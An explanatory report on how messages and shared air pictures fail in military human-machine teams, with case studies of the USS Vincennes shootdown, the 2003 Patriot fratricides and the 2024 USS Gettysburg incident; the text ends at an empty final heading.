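# Human-machine teams in defence: how messages and shared pictures fail, and how to test for it

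## What human-machine teams share, and how that can fail

A human-machine team consists of people and at least one machine that can make some decisions itself, working on a task that neither does alone. Armed forces use such teams to track aircraft, find targets in imagery, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles. The members depend on the messages they exchange and on a common record of what is around them. Both can fail even when every component works as designed, and the team may then miss an attack or fire at a friendly aircraft.

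Suppose a friendly jet is returning to a warship at night. The pilot assumes the crew knows the jet is friendly, because a controller greeted the pilot by call sign ten minutes ago. Since then, the jet has crossed an area that the ship's radar covers badly, and the automated tracker lost it and deleted its record, including the label "friend". A minute later, the tracker opened a new record labelled "unknown", based on position reports from another ship that arrive 12 seconds late. The crew has just heard a warning of missiles from that direction and mistakes the new symbol for one. The pilot's assumption, the tracker's record and the crew's interpretation now all differ, even though nothing has broken.

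### The team and its shared picture

The tracker counts as a member of this team because its output changes what the crew does. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, a drone that classifies targets on its own may change its operator's next decision, and the operator's rules of engagement limit what the drone does. An artillery piece is only a tool under this definition because it produces no behaviour or information of its own that the crew must account for. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) bases its test on whether an AI system takes on roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other team members. People still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for a machine. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues,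 2025) lists ten related concepts, including human-autonomy teaming and human-AI teaming, but the differences between them matter little for the failures discussed here.

A human-machine team works from a concept of operations, a written account of who does what, who tells whom what, and what happens when something fails. Its members inform and command one another over channels such as voice, text, data links, displays and controls. The shared picture is the team's common record of where things are and what they are. People see it on displays, and machines use it as data.

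A world model is narrower. It is what one member takes the situation to be at a given moment. For a person this is a belief, and for a machine it is the data on which its program acts. Divergence means a difference between two members' world models, or between a world model and the facts. The National Academies see ample opportunity for divergence in these teams, because people and AI systems draw on different sensors and interpret the input differently. Some divergence is harmless. The pilot does not need to know how many missiles the ship carries, but the pilot, tracker and crew do need to agree on whose jet this is.

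Three pieces of equipment recur in the accidents and trials. A track is the record that a combat system keeps of one detected object, with its number, position, motion and identity. Systems store information about an object under its track number, so losing the track can also mean losing the identity. Masinsin's *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (2000), a study of US air defence, describes the same pattern as the tracker's lapse in the scene. If a radar loses an aircraft for long enough, the system drops the track with everything attached to it, and somebody must identify the aircraft again.

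Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a dead transponder in the aircraft or a faulty interrogator on a ship can also cause it. In 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter without knowing that the ship's IFF system was failing.

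US and allied ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks and orders over a data link called Link 16. Stevens, in *Single Integrated Air Picture*, calls it the primary network that all the US services use to build a common air picture.

### What a message has to do

*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) begins its review of communication models with Claude Shannon's 1948 model. In it, a source produces a message, a transmitter encodes it, noise disturbs the signal, and a receiver decodes what is left. Shannon had telephones and radio in mind, and his model ends when the message is received. A team also needs someone to send the message, the message to arrive in time, and the receiver to understand it as the sender meant it and then act on it or acknowledge it. Communication can fail at any of these steps.

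A team member may have information and never send it. In the US forces that Masinsin describes, only a few specialised units could identify an aircraft that did not cooperate. Their operators passed the result on by voice, and other operators typed it into the data link by hand. If the person typing is busy, the identification does not get onto the link.

It is easier to see when messages fail to arrive. During one sampling period, the cruiser USS Horne, using the older Link 11 data link, reached other units 80% of the time on the best radio frequency and less than 15% on the worst. With a connection that poor, a report may arrive only after the aircraft it describes has moved on.

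A team member can receive a message perfectly and still misunderstand it. Baker and colleagues describe a squad leader calling out a vehicle "at our 3 o'clock", which works only if everyone takes 12 o'clock to be the same direction. A ground robot that measured bearings from its own chassis would receive every word and still point its camera the wrong way. People guard against this by looking for evidence that the listener has understood, such as a nod or a question, a process linguists call grounding.

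The last failure is a message that gets no response. In another of the review's examples, a team leader spots a target and asks a rifleman to confirm it, but the radio operator speaks next, about something else. The leader cannot tell whether the rifleman agreed, did not see the target or did not hear the request. The usual remedy is closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms it. A machine's automatic receipt cannot replace this, because a receipt from the link proves only that the data arrived, not that a person read the message or a program used it.

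The harm from such failures is hard to measure. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that communication errors contributed to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents in the preceding 20 years, but that figure depends heavily on how causes are assigned, because most accidents have several. They also summarise a 2018 meta-analysis, which found that a team's performance depends more on the quality of what its members say than on how often they communicate.

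### Five errors of a shared picture

Even when messages get through, the record they build can be wrong. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), by the US military's SIAP System Engineering Task Force, is the most careful attempt to measure this for aircraft. It defines eight measures of an air picture's quality, most of which compare the tracks on a unit's system with the objects actually in the sky. Masinsin provides examples of failures, many of them from a large identification exercise in 1999. The equipment has changed since then, so these cases show how a picture goes wrong but are weak evidence of how often it does today.

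An object may be missing from the shared picture. The task force measures this as completeness, the number of real objects with at least one track divided by the number of real objects present. The US Marine Corps' air defence centre of the time could hold 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that without displaying them. Traffic off the Virginia coast exceeded that limit at busy hours, so an operator there would have seen a full, orderly screen with no mark for the surplus aircraft.

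An object's displayed position may be out of date. The error is the object's speed multiplied by the delay. The jet in the scene, flying at 250 metres a second and shown where it was 12 seconds ago, is 250 × 12 = 3,000 metres from its symbol. Software can project the symbol forward along the last known course, which works until the pilot turns. The task force did not measure lateness separately, reasoning that late data already lower the other scores, especially the one for position accuracy.

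Late reports also contribute to duplicate tracks. If the ship's own radar detects the jet at its true position while the link still shows it 3 kilometres behind, the software that matches reports may treat them as two aircraft. Differences in how radars are aligned to north have the same effect. An error of 3 milliradians, about a sixth of a degree, shifts the reported position of an aircraft 300 kilometres away by 900 metres. Testers can measure duplication by the number of tracks per tracked object, which should be 1. Observers of the 1999 exercise noted frequent duplicates. They are dangerous because a crew may label one symbol as friendly and treat the other as a threat.

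A track may carry the wrong label. In the same exercise, tracks of friendly aircraft became associated with hostile groups, mainly because the systems swapped tracks or matched reports to the wrong aircraft, which moved correct labels to other objects.

Finally, a picture may show more certainty than the data allow. Link 16 had eight identity categories, including "suspect", which the older Link 11 lacked. When a unit passed a suspect track from Link 16 to Link 11, the receiving system could change it to "unknown" or "hostile", or fail to display it at all. If the track became "hostile", the receiving ship saw a tentative identification as a firm one. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's measures would barely detect this change. Its example scoring rules count both "suspect" and "hostile" as correct for an enemy aircraft and incorrect for a friend, so changing one to the other does not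 affect the score.

### Visible disagreement and false agreement

A difference that people can see is often useful, because it gives them a reason to ask about it and a chance to find the error. Masinsin shows one track, number 1057, that one unit labelled "hostile" while a radar aircraft labelled it "unknown". But operators had to settle such conflicts by voice while the target came closer.

In false agreement, human and machine rely on the same wrong data, so their world models match each other but not the facts. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) use an existing list of five possible outcomes when comparing two people's answers about a situation: both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. Earlier researchers had called the last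 outcome shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues do not count it as shared awareness, and argue that a score which ignores error makes a team look better than it is.

Measures of air pictures can have the same problem. One of the task force's eight measures, commonality, is the share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity. If every screen in a fleet labelled the returning jet "hostile", the fleet would score full marks for that track. A separate measure of correct identity would reveal the mistake, but only if the testers knew what the jet was. If they don't know, the document suggests estimating most of the measures by comparing units with one another or by looking for inconsistencies over time. Neither method would detect an error that all units share and that stays the same over time.

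This is why a human check can add little. Suppose a tracker labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and an operator with separate evidence, such as a voice call to the pilot, misses one in ten of these errors. Together they mislabel one friendly aircraft in 1,000. An operator who sees only the tracker's display has no grounds for overruling it, so the error rate stays close to one in 100, even though the procedure still lists two checks.

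Measured cases look much more like the second arrangement. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two automated agents that sorted 82,332 test cases. Each was wrong a little under a fifth of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. When the first agent erred, the second also erred about 69% of the time. About 57% of all errors occurred when the two agreed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have missed them.

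Both of those agents were machines, and a person might do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. On 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, 77% of the people who saw its suggestions adopted them when the model was right, and 61% did when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who adopted the suggestion answered correctly 22% of the time, against 29% for people who rejected it. The questions were hard and had nothing to do with defence, so the percentages will not apply to a ship's crew. It is more useful to know that the same lopsided pattern did not appear in a second arrangement, where people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

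The value of a second opinion therefore depends on where it comes from. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats correlated errors as the most dangerous kind, and argues that even a mediocre AI adviser improves safety if it catches what people tend to miss. The same reasoning applies to a person who checks a machine. A voice call, a second sensor or a look out of the window is a better check than another operator at the same display. Checks also need to be repeated. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) argue that agreement on a single output is no longer enough when AI systems pursue open-ended courses of action, and that people and machine must keep renewing their agreement as plans unfold and priorities shift.

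### How widely forces use such teams

The best-known form is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and takes its tasks from the pilot. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) reports that the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India were each developing at least one by August 2023. A 2022 US Navy force design, cited by Kaushal and colleagues, combined 373 crewed ships with about 150 uncrewed vessels. Trials of uncrewed boats and combat aircraft continued through 2025 and 2026.

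Software that is not part of a vehicle went into use earlier and drew less notice. The US Air Force said in September 2021 that it had used target-recognition algorithms in a live operation for the first time, and Ukrainian forces have used AI to translate and analyse intercepted Russian communications. The Atlantic Council judges that the overwhelming majority of interactions between people and AI agents involve algorithms with no physical form.

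## USS Vincennes, 1988, and Patriot, 2003: wrong labels in automated air defence

Air defence crews have worked with decision-making software for decades. They may have only minutes to judge an aircraft they cannot see, so the software tracks it, helps classify it and, in some modes, fires. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In each case the human-machine team mislabelled a harmless aircraft and did not correct the label in time.

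### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which held second-by-second data on every track and recorded many of the operators' button presses. The investigators could therefore compare the crew's testimony with the data on the crew's consoles.

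Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A standing order required US ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a suspicious label before anyone had looked at how it was flying.

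In the table, times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet, track number 4474 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, number changes to 4131 | Several operators examine the track |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
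| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil-type IFF reply only | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The warnings go unanswered; at 20 miles the captain holds fire |
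| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator reports a descent |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet; hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room.

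Voice communication was also poor. The ship reserved one internal circuit for the officers coordinating the fight, but many other operators had joined it. The circuit became so degraded that the crew had to keep switching between it and a second one. Operators knew the standard way of addressing one another but did not always use it. At 06:51 one officer noticed the slow climb, stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody had the task of checking it against the data, and the label stayed as it was.

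Most of the radio warnings addressed an "unidentified" or "Iranian" aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, and more than half went out on a military frequency that US crews did not expect airliners to answer. Only one warning in the timeline quoted a transponder code, which an airline pilot could have recognised. It came from another ship, the frigate USS Sides, less than a minute before Rogers fired. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be monitoring the civil distress frequency.

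### How the airliner acquired a fighter's reply

Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes. Mode II is military, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The tapes show that Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, with code 6760, which the airport had assigned. But at 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

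The supervisor had read it on a separate device, the remote control indicator, which accepts replies only from a chosen distance, known as the range gate. When an operator selected an aircraft, the gate moved to that aircraft's position but did not follow it. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, and its reply would have appeared on the supervisor's device as if it came from the airliner. Layers of air near the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, which made such a reply easier to receive.

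The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry established where the gate was and that the Aegis track contained no Mode II reply. It only inferred that the reply came from the airfield, and it never identified the aircraft that sent it. The inquiry also suggested that operators had confused the code with an Iranian C-130 transport's, but the C-130 took off at 06:54, too late to explain a report made four minutes earlier.

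The tactical information coordinator, who managed the tracks, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. This should have weakened the case for an F-14, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, sometimes followed civil air routes and could fly with their radars off. Almost everything that suggested an airliner was also compatible with a fighter posing as one. The crew was also wrong about the aircraft's altitude, which Fogarty considered one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

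Meanwhile, an operator had labelled the symbol on the large display "F-14", and the air-warfare adviser had repeated the label to the regional commander by radio. The commander could not check it because he had no usable real-time data link, but he agreed that the ship could fire after a warning. His consent looked like a second opinion, although it was based on the same single reading.

### One aircraft, two numbers

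Ships that share tracks over a data link need a common number for each object. The Vincennes and the Sides both detected the airliner within about a minute. The Vincennes reported it as 4474 and the Sides as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two reports to one aircraft, kept 4131 and sent an instruction over the link to drop 4474.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis based partly on interviews with Rogers, explains why this was dangerous. Each ship had its own block of numbers, 4400 to 4576 for the Vincennes and 3400 to 3576 for the Sides. According to Rogers, the Sides had taken its number from the wrong block. Aegis then made the change automatically, without alerting the operators. A crew member who knew the aircraft as 4474 would learn of the change only by noticing the new number on a display.

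The old number, 4474, was now free. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, as 4474. Rogers identified the aircraft as a US Navy A-6 that another destroyer, USS Spruance, had numbered 4474. For a short time, anyone on the Vincennes who looked up 4474 would therefore have found a valid number assigned to a real aircraft, but not the aircraft they were looking for.

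At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The U.S. Department of Defense's redacted public version included this entry, but the entries on the automatic renumbering and the Manchester's report were blank. Readers could see that the airliner had once been 4474 and that an operator later looked at a distant 4474, but not how the number had passed from one aircraft to the other.

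### Why the crew reported a descent

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. But the tactical information coordinator began reporting a descent when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and three others on watch also believed it was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this by far the most puzzling mistake.

The inquiry offered several explanations but proved none. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the data to it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two figures on the display. An air controller's memory of the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles did have a clear source, because the falling airliner was at that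 altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

Rogers later put more weight on the track number. In his account, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" and an operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console then returned data on the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Parts of the official timeline fit this explanation well. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away. Aegis recorded it at 8,400 feet, but the Navy jet was at 11,900 feet at about that moment. The consoles listed a track's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings. Anyone who saw 11,900 feet and then the airliner's true 9,200 would have concluded that it had dropped 2,700 feet, when it had climbed. Two crew members also remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots,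 much closer to the Navy jet's 448 than to the airliner's 380. No witness described making this comparison, so it remains an inference.

The timing is harder to reconcile, because Track 4474 left the system 40 seconds after the five-second look, apparently before the coordinator began reporting a descent at about 06:53:45. A single wrong look-up could have given the coordinator the idea of a descent, but it does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting one while a console showed the aircraft climbing. There may have been other look-ups that the tapes missed, since they did not preserve what Rogers and his two senior advisers called up on their own consoles.

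Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", but he tested only whether 4131 had stood for two aircraft, whereas Rogers's account depends on 4474. Dotterway compared the recorded and remembered figures statistically and sided with Rogers, though she relied on the unclassified report and on interviews with Rogers, whose reputation was at stake. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the US Navy's director of history, presents the exchange about 4474 as fact. The reuse of the number is well established, but its role in the false report is only plausible.

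The wrong picture persisted after the engagement. That afternoon, the Vincennes's written report still had the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but it had been climbing inside the corridor.

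### Blame and remedies after 1988

The case for operator error is strong but incomplete. The air-warfare adviser could have seen at a glance on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Another officer pressed "engage" several times while the console displayed a prompt to choose a weapon. A colleague, waiting for that officer's authorisation, pressed the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times.

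But Rogers had also changed how the crew worked. He placed his most trusted air-defence officer beside him to advise him and to report to the regional commander by radio. This left a less experienced officer as coordinator, acting largely as a console operator. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, concluded that the arrangement had removed a double check.

The Aegis sensors worked. Fogarty judged that the system had functioned as designed and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. But the crew's mistakes corresponded closely to features of that design: an IFF gate that stayed behind when the aircraft moved, large displays that could not show altitude in real time and track numbers that changed without an alert.

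The reviewers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He also doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, but Crist thought the last of them might have been.

The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, saw an aircraft at 11,000 feet with no sign of a fighter's radar and judged it to be no threat. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner but did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture. Carlson's judgement weakens Crowe's argument, though the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides and he was under less pressure.

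Fogarty recommended that the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft, that the large displays show altitude, and that some practice targets fly airliner routes with airliner codes. Crowe asked for an indicator of climb or descent. None of the recommendations for Aegis itself dealt with the silent change of track number.

The Navy also started TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress, which produced new displays and team training. Its researchers reported better performance in simulators, which is useful evidence about training but little evidence about accidents at sea. US warships did not shoot down another airliner in the next three decades, but such events are so rare that this would probably have been true without any reform. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a friendly fighter.

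### The Tornado: a wrong class and no wider picture

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software classifies objects by how they move and whether they answer IFF signals. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at qualifying targets unless someone stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In findings published in 2004, the British board of inquiry criticised the classification rules for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. Such missiles are normally launched from the air, and Iraqi combat aircraft stayed on the ground throughout the invasion, so almost any alarm of this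 kind was going to be false.

The crew had few ways to check the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no direct data link to a wider air picture, on which the Tornado might have appeared as a returning friendly aircraft. The jet did not answer their IFF query. The board thought the jet's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not have shown in the cockpit. The battery was sending encrypted queries correctly but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that could have served as a second check.

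The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they chose to fire. There was a human in the loop, but the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Like the operator in the earlier example who sees only the tracker's display, they had no separate evidence. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing.

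The fault lay in the program's rules and in a decision to operate the battery before its links had arrived. The software did not malfunction, since it applied those rules correctly, and calling this operator error would blame people for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

### The F/A-18: an order that meant something else to the machine

On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. This time the equipment had indicated a ballistic missile. The battery was also in contact with its battalion's command post, but the false threat appeared there too, and neither had independent evidence of a missile.

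Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) gives the most detailed public account of the firing. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had started keeping their launchers on standby to prevent a hasty shot. When the supposed ballistic missile appeared, the crews had seconds to react, and the officer at the command post ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant to prepare for a decision, but the system was in automatic mode and had a target that met its criteria, so it fired once the launchers were ready. According to Scharre, radar interference had created a false track, and the missiles hit White's jet, which was in their path.

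The precaution added a human step without making clear what that step would do. The officer understood "ready" as a stage before permission to fire, but in automatic mode it served as that permission. A written concept of operations could have exposed the mismatch by listing, for each mode, which human action releases a missile.

"Machine error" describes this case better than it describes the Tornado case, because the threat on the screen did not exist. But the false track led to a launch only because someone gave a command whose effect depended on the system's mode, and the team could not compare its track with other sensors.

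The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both losses and a third incident. In the third, Fox News reported, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar in response. Each side had wrongly labelled the other as a threat.

The panel considered Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success and credited it with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 objects Patriot brought down were therefore friendly aircraft, but that ratio exaggerates how often the software erred. The panel noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot radars possibly millions of chances to detect a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very low error rate could produce a few shootdowns, so commanders would learn almost nothing about the risk from a test with a few dozen friendly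 tracks.

According to SpaceNews, the board's summary named three causes: Patriot had too much autonomy, the identification systems performed poorly, and the forces could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel, which called the long-standing identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix.

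### Hawley on supervising automated weapons

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied its crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had changed the operator's job from controlling engagements to supervising a machine that controlled them, and that the Army had not worked out what the new job required.

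A supervisor of this kind spends long periods watching software that is nearly always right and must recognise within seconds the rare case in which it is wrong. People do this badly because they lose vigilance when little happens and lose the skill of judging tracks when they seldom practise it. Hawley found that Patriot training relied heavily on rehearsed drills, which teach a crew to carry out an engagement smoothly but give it little practice in questioning whether the engagement is right. Earlier tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, yet crews went to war without understanding well when this was likely to happen.

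The board recommended giving operators a larger part in choosing targets, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision. Hawley argues that such a decision amounts to control only when the person has enough expertise, information and time to reach a different answer from the machine. A serious objection is that a salvo of ballistic missiles may leave no time to deliberate, and slowing every shot could lead to the deaths of people Patriot protects. This supports automatic fire against missiles during an actual attack, but not when there is little sign of an attack and the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

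Hawley's diagnosis does not fit the Vincennes. Patriot's crews trusted their machine too much, whereas the Vincennes's officers trusted one another's spoken reports over a machine that had the altitude right. A general instruction to trust automation less would have helped in 2003 but might have made things worse in 1988.

### Whether the Patriot reforms worked

The Army revised Patriot's software and procedures after 2003, but little evidence on the results has been published, and some of it is discouraging. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, noted in 2005 that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A live shot at one practice missile can show that the interceptor works, but not whether the crew would hold fire on a friendly jet whose transponder has failed.

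A user test of new Patriot software was held between May 2012 and January 2013, a decade after the shootdowns. DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, the problem at the centre of Hawley's work. Tests of two earlier software versions had shown the same weakness, and many experienced operators had left the unit shortly before this test.

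## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a crew that did not know its identification system was failing

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected moments before a missile hit it. The second missile passed just behind the other jet and exploded in the water. The cruiser's control room crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area for more than a year.

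The Navy published its investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, on 4 December 2025. Many of its 152 pages are heavily redacted, and Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote from it at length. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg carried one of the most modern Aegis systems in service. But the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch the night of the shootdown thought it was working.

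### Weeks of faults, mostly away from the carrier

The Gettysburg was responsible for directing air defence for the whole strike group, the carrier and its escorts, but had little practice doing so with these ships and aircraft. It operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A joint exercise before the deployment lasted two days instead of the planned ten, because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," a strike group official told the investigators. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the air strikes that led to the accident.

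Sailing with the carrier would also have given the crew an easy way to find identification faults. A carrier's jets take off and land all day and are known to be friendly, so the cruiser's crew can check whether each one appears as a friend on their screens.

Early in the deployment, the Navy had noticed a "significant degradation" in the system the Gettysburg used to exchange data with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected tracking, identification and the coordination of weapons. Link 16 had also become less reliable and dropped out repeatedly in the days before the shootdown.

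The IFF system was worse. Several crew members told investigators that it failed often. The investigators listed four symptoms, two of which involved "video", the radar term for the raw replies shown on a screen before software turns them into tracks.

| Reported symptom | What it means | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| "Stale IFF video" | Old replies stay on the display | The reply marks where the aircraft was, and its present position may look unanswered |
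| "Not displaying M5 video" | Replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, do not appear | A fighter that answers correctly seems to be silent |
| "Not correlating with CEC" | Replies do not attach to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that merges radar data from several units | The ship has both the track and the reply, but the track has no identity |
| "IFF spiral tracks" | Probably false tracks that curl around instead of following the aircraft | Symbols move in ways that no aircraft would |

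The investigators' list gives only the names. The explanations follow ordinary radar usage, and the one for spiral tracks is the least certain.

All four faults were intermittent, which made them harder to deal with than a complete breakdown. If an IFF system stops working completely, every aircraft loses its reply and somebody notices within minutes. An intermittent fault leaves some aircraft correctly labelled, and each correct label is a reason to believe the system works. A sailor who knew that the IFF had failed several times on this cruise therefore might not realise that it was failing now.

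Link 16 should have provided a second way to recognise the jets. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, explains that an aircraft's Link 16 terminal regularly transmits its position and identity to other units in a message known as PPLI, without anyone speaking. The ship does not have to query the aircraft first, so a faulty IFF interrogator should not matter. But the investigators also listed a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among the ship's deficiencies, so both ways of identifying a friendly aircraft were unreliable at the same time.

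The strike group did little about the IFF failures, and the crew did not properly report the technical problems up the chain of command. As a result, the admiral's staff had no good reason to assign another ship to direct air defence, or to add a voice check for returning aircraft.

### How the picture fell apart on 21 December

The Truman's jets took off at about 17:00 to strike Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the raid. The air wing had prepared a brief on air defence, but the strike group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some of the units involved never received it. According to the investigation, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the raid, the plan for the aircraft to leave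 and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

Link 16 failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shots at 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. (Air Force Times gives no time zone for the outage. If its times are local, the gap was longer.) The outage therefore cannot explain the missing labels by itself, but it may still have done harm by depriving the cruiser's crew of a continuous record of which jets were in the air and what they were doing.

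The Houthis retaliated for the raid sooner than the Navy had expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders responded by reassigning some of the strike jets to air defence. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to object. His crew had not understood the original plan for the jets' return, and the change made it even harder for them to keep count of the jets still flying.

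The air defence jets were then ordered back to the carrier. While they were returning, a new team took over in the cruiser's control room, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF malfunction. One of the ship's helicopters was also landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar surveillance aircraft, might have filled the gap, but its radar was having trouble too.

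Voice radio did not make up for any of this. Some calls went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. People on the Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team concluded they were cruise missiles.

Aegis failed to label the jets as friendly, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. Nothing in the public parts of the investigation suggests that Aegis itself classified them that way. The crew's conclusion is harder to understand because one of the jets was a tanker that had just refuelled the other, and tankers fly in a steady, predictable way. The explanation may be in the redacted passages.

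### What a missing reply meant to the crew

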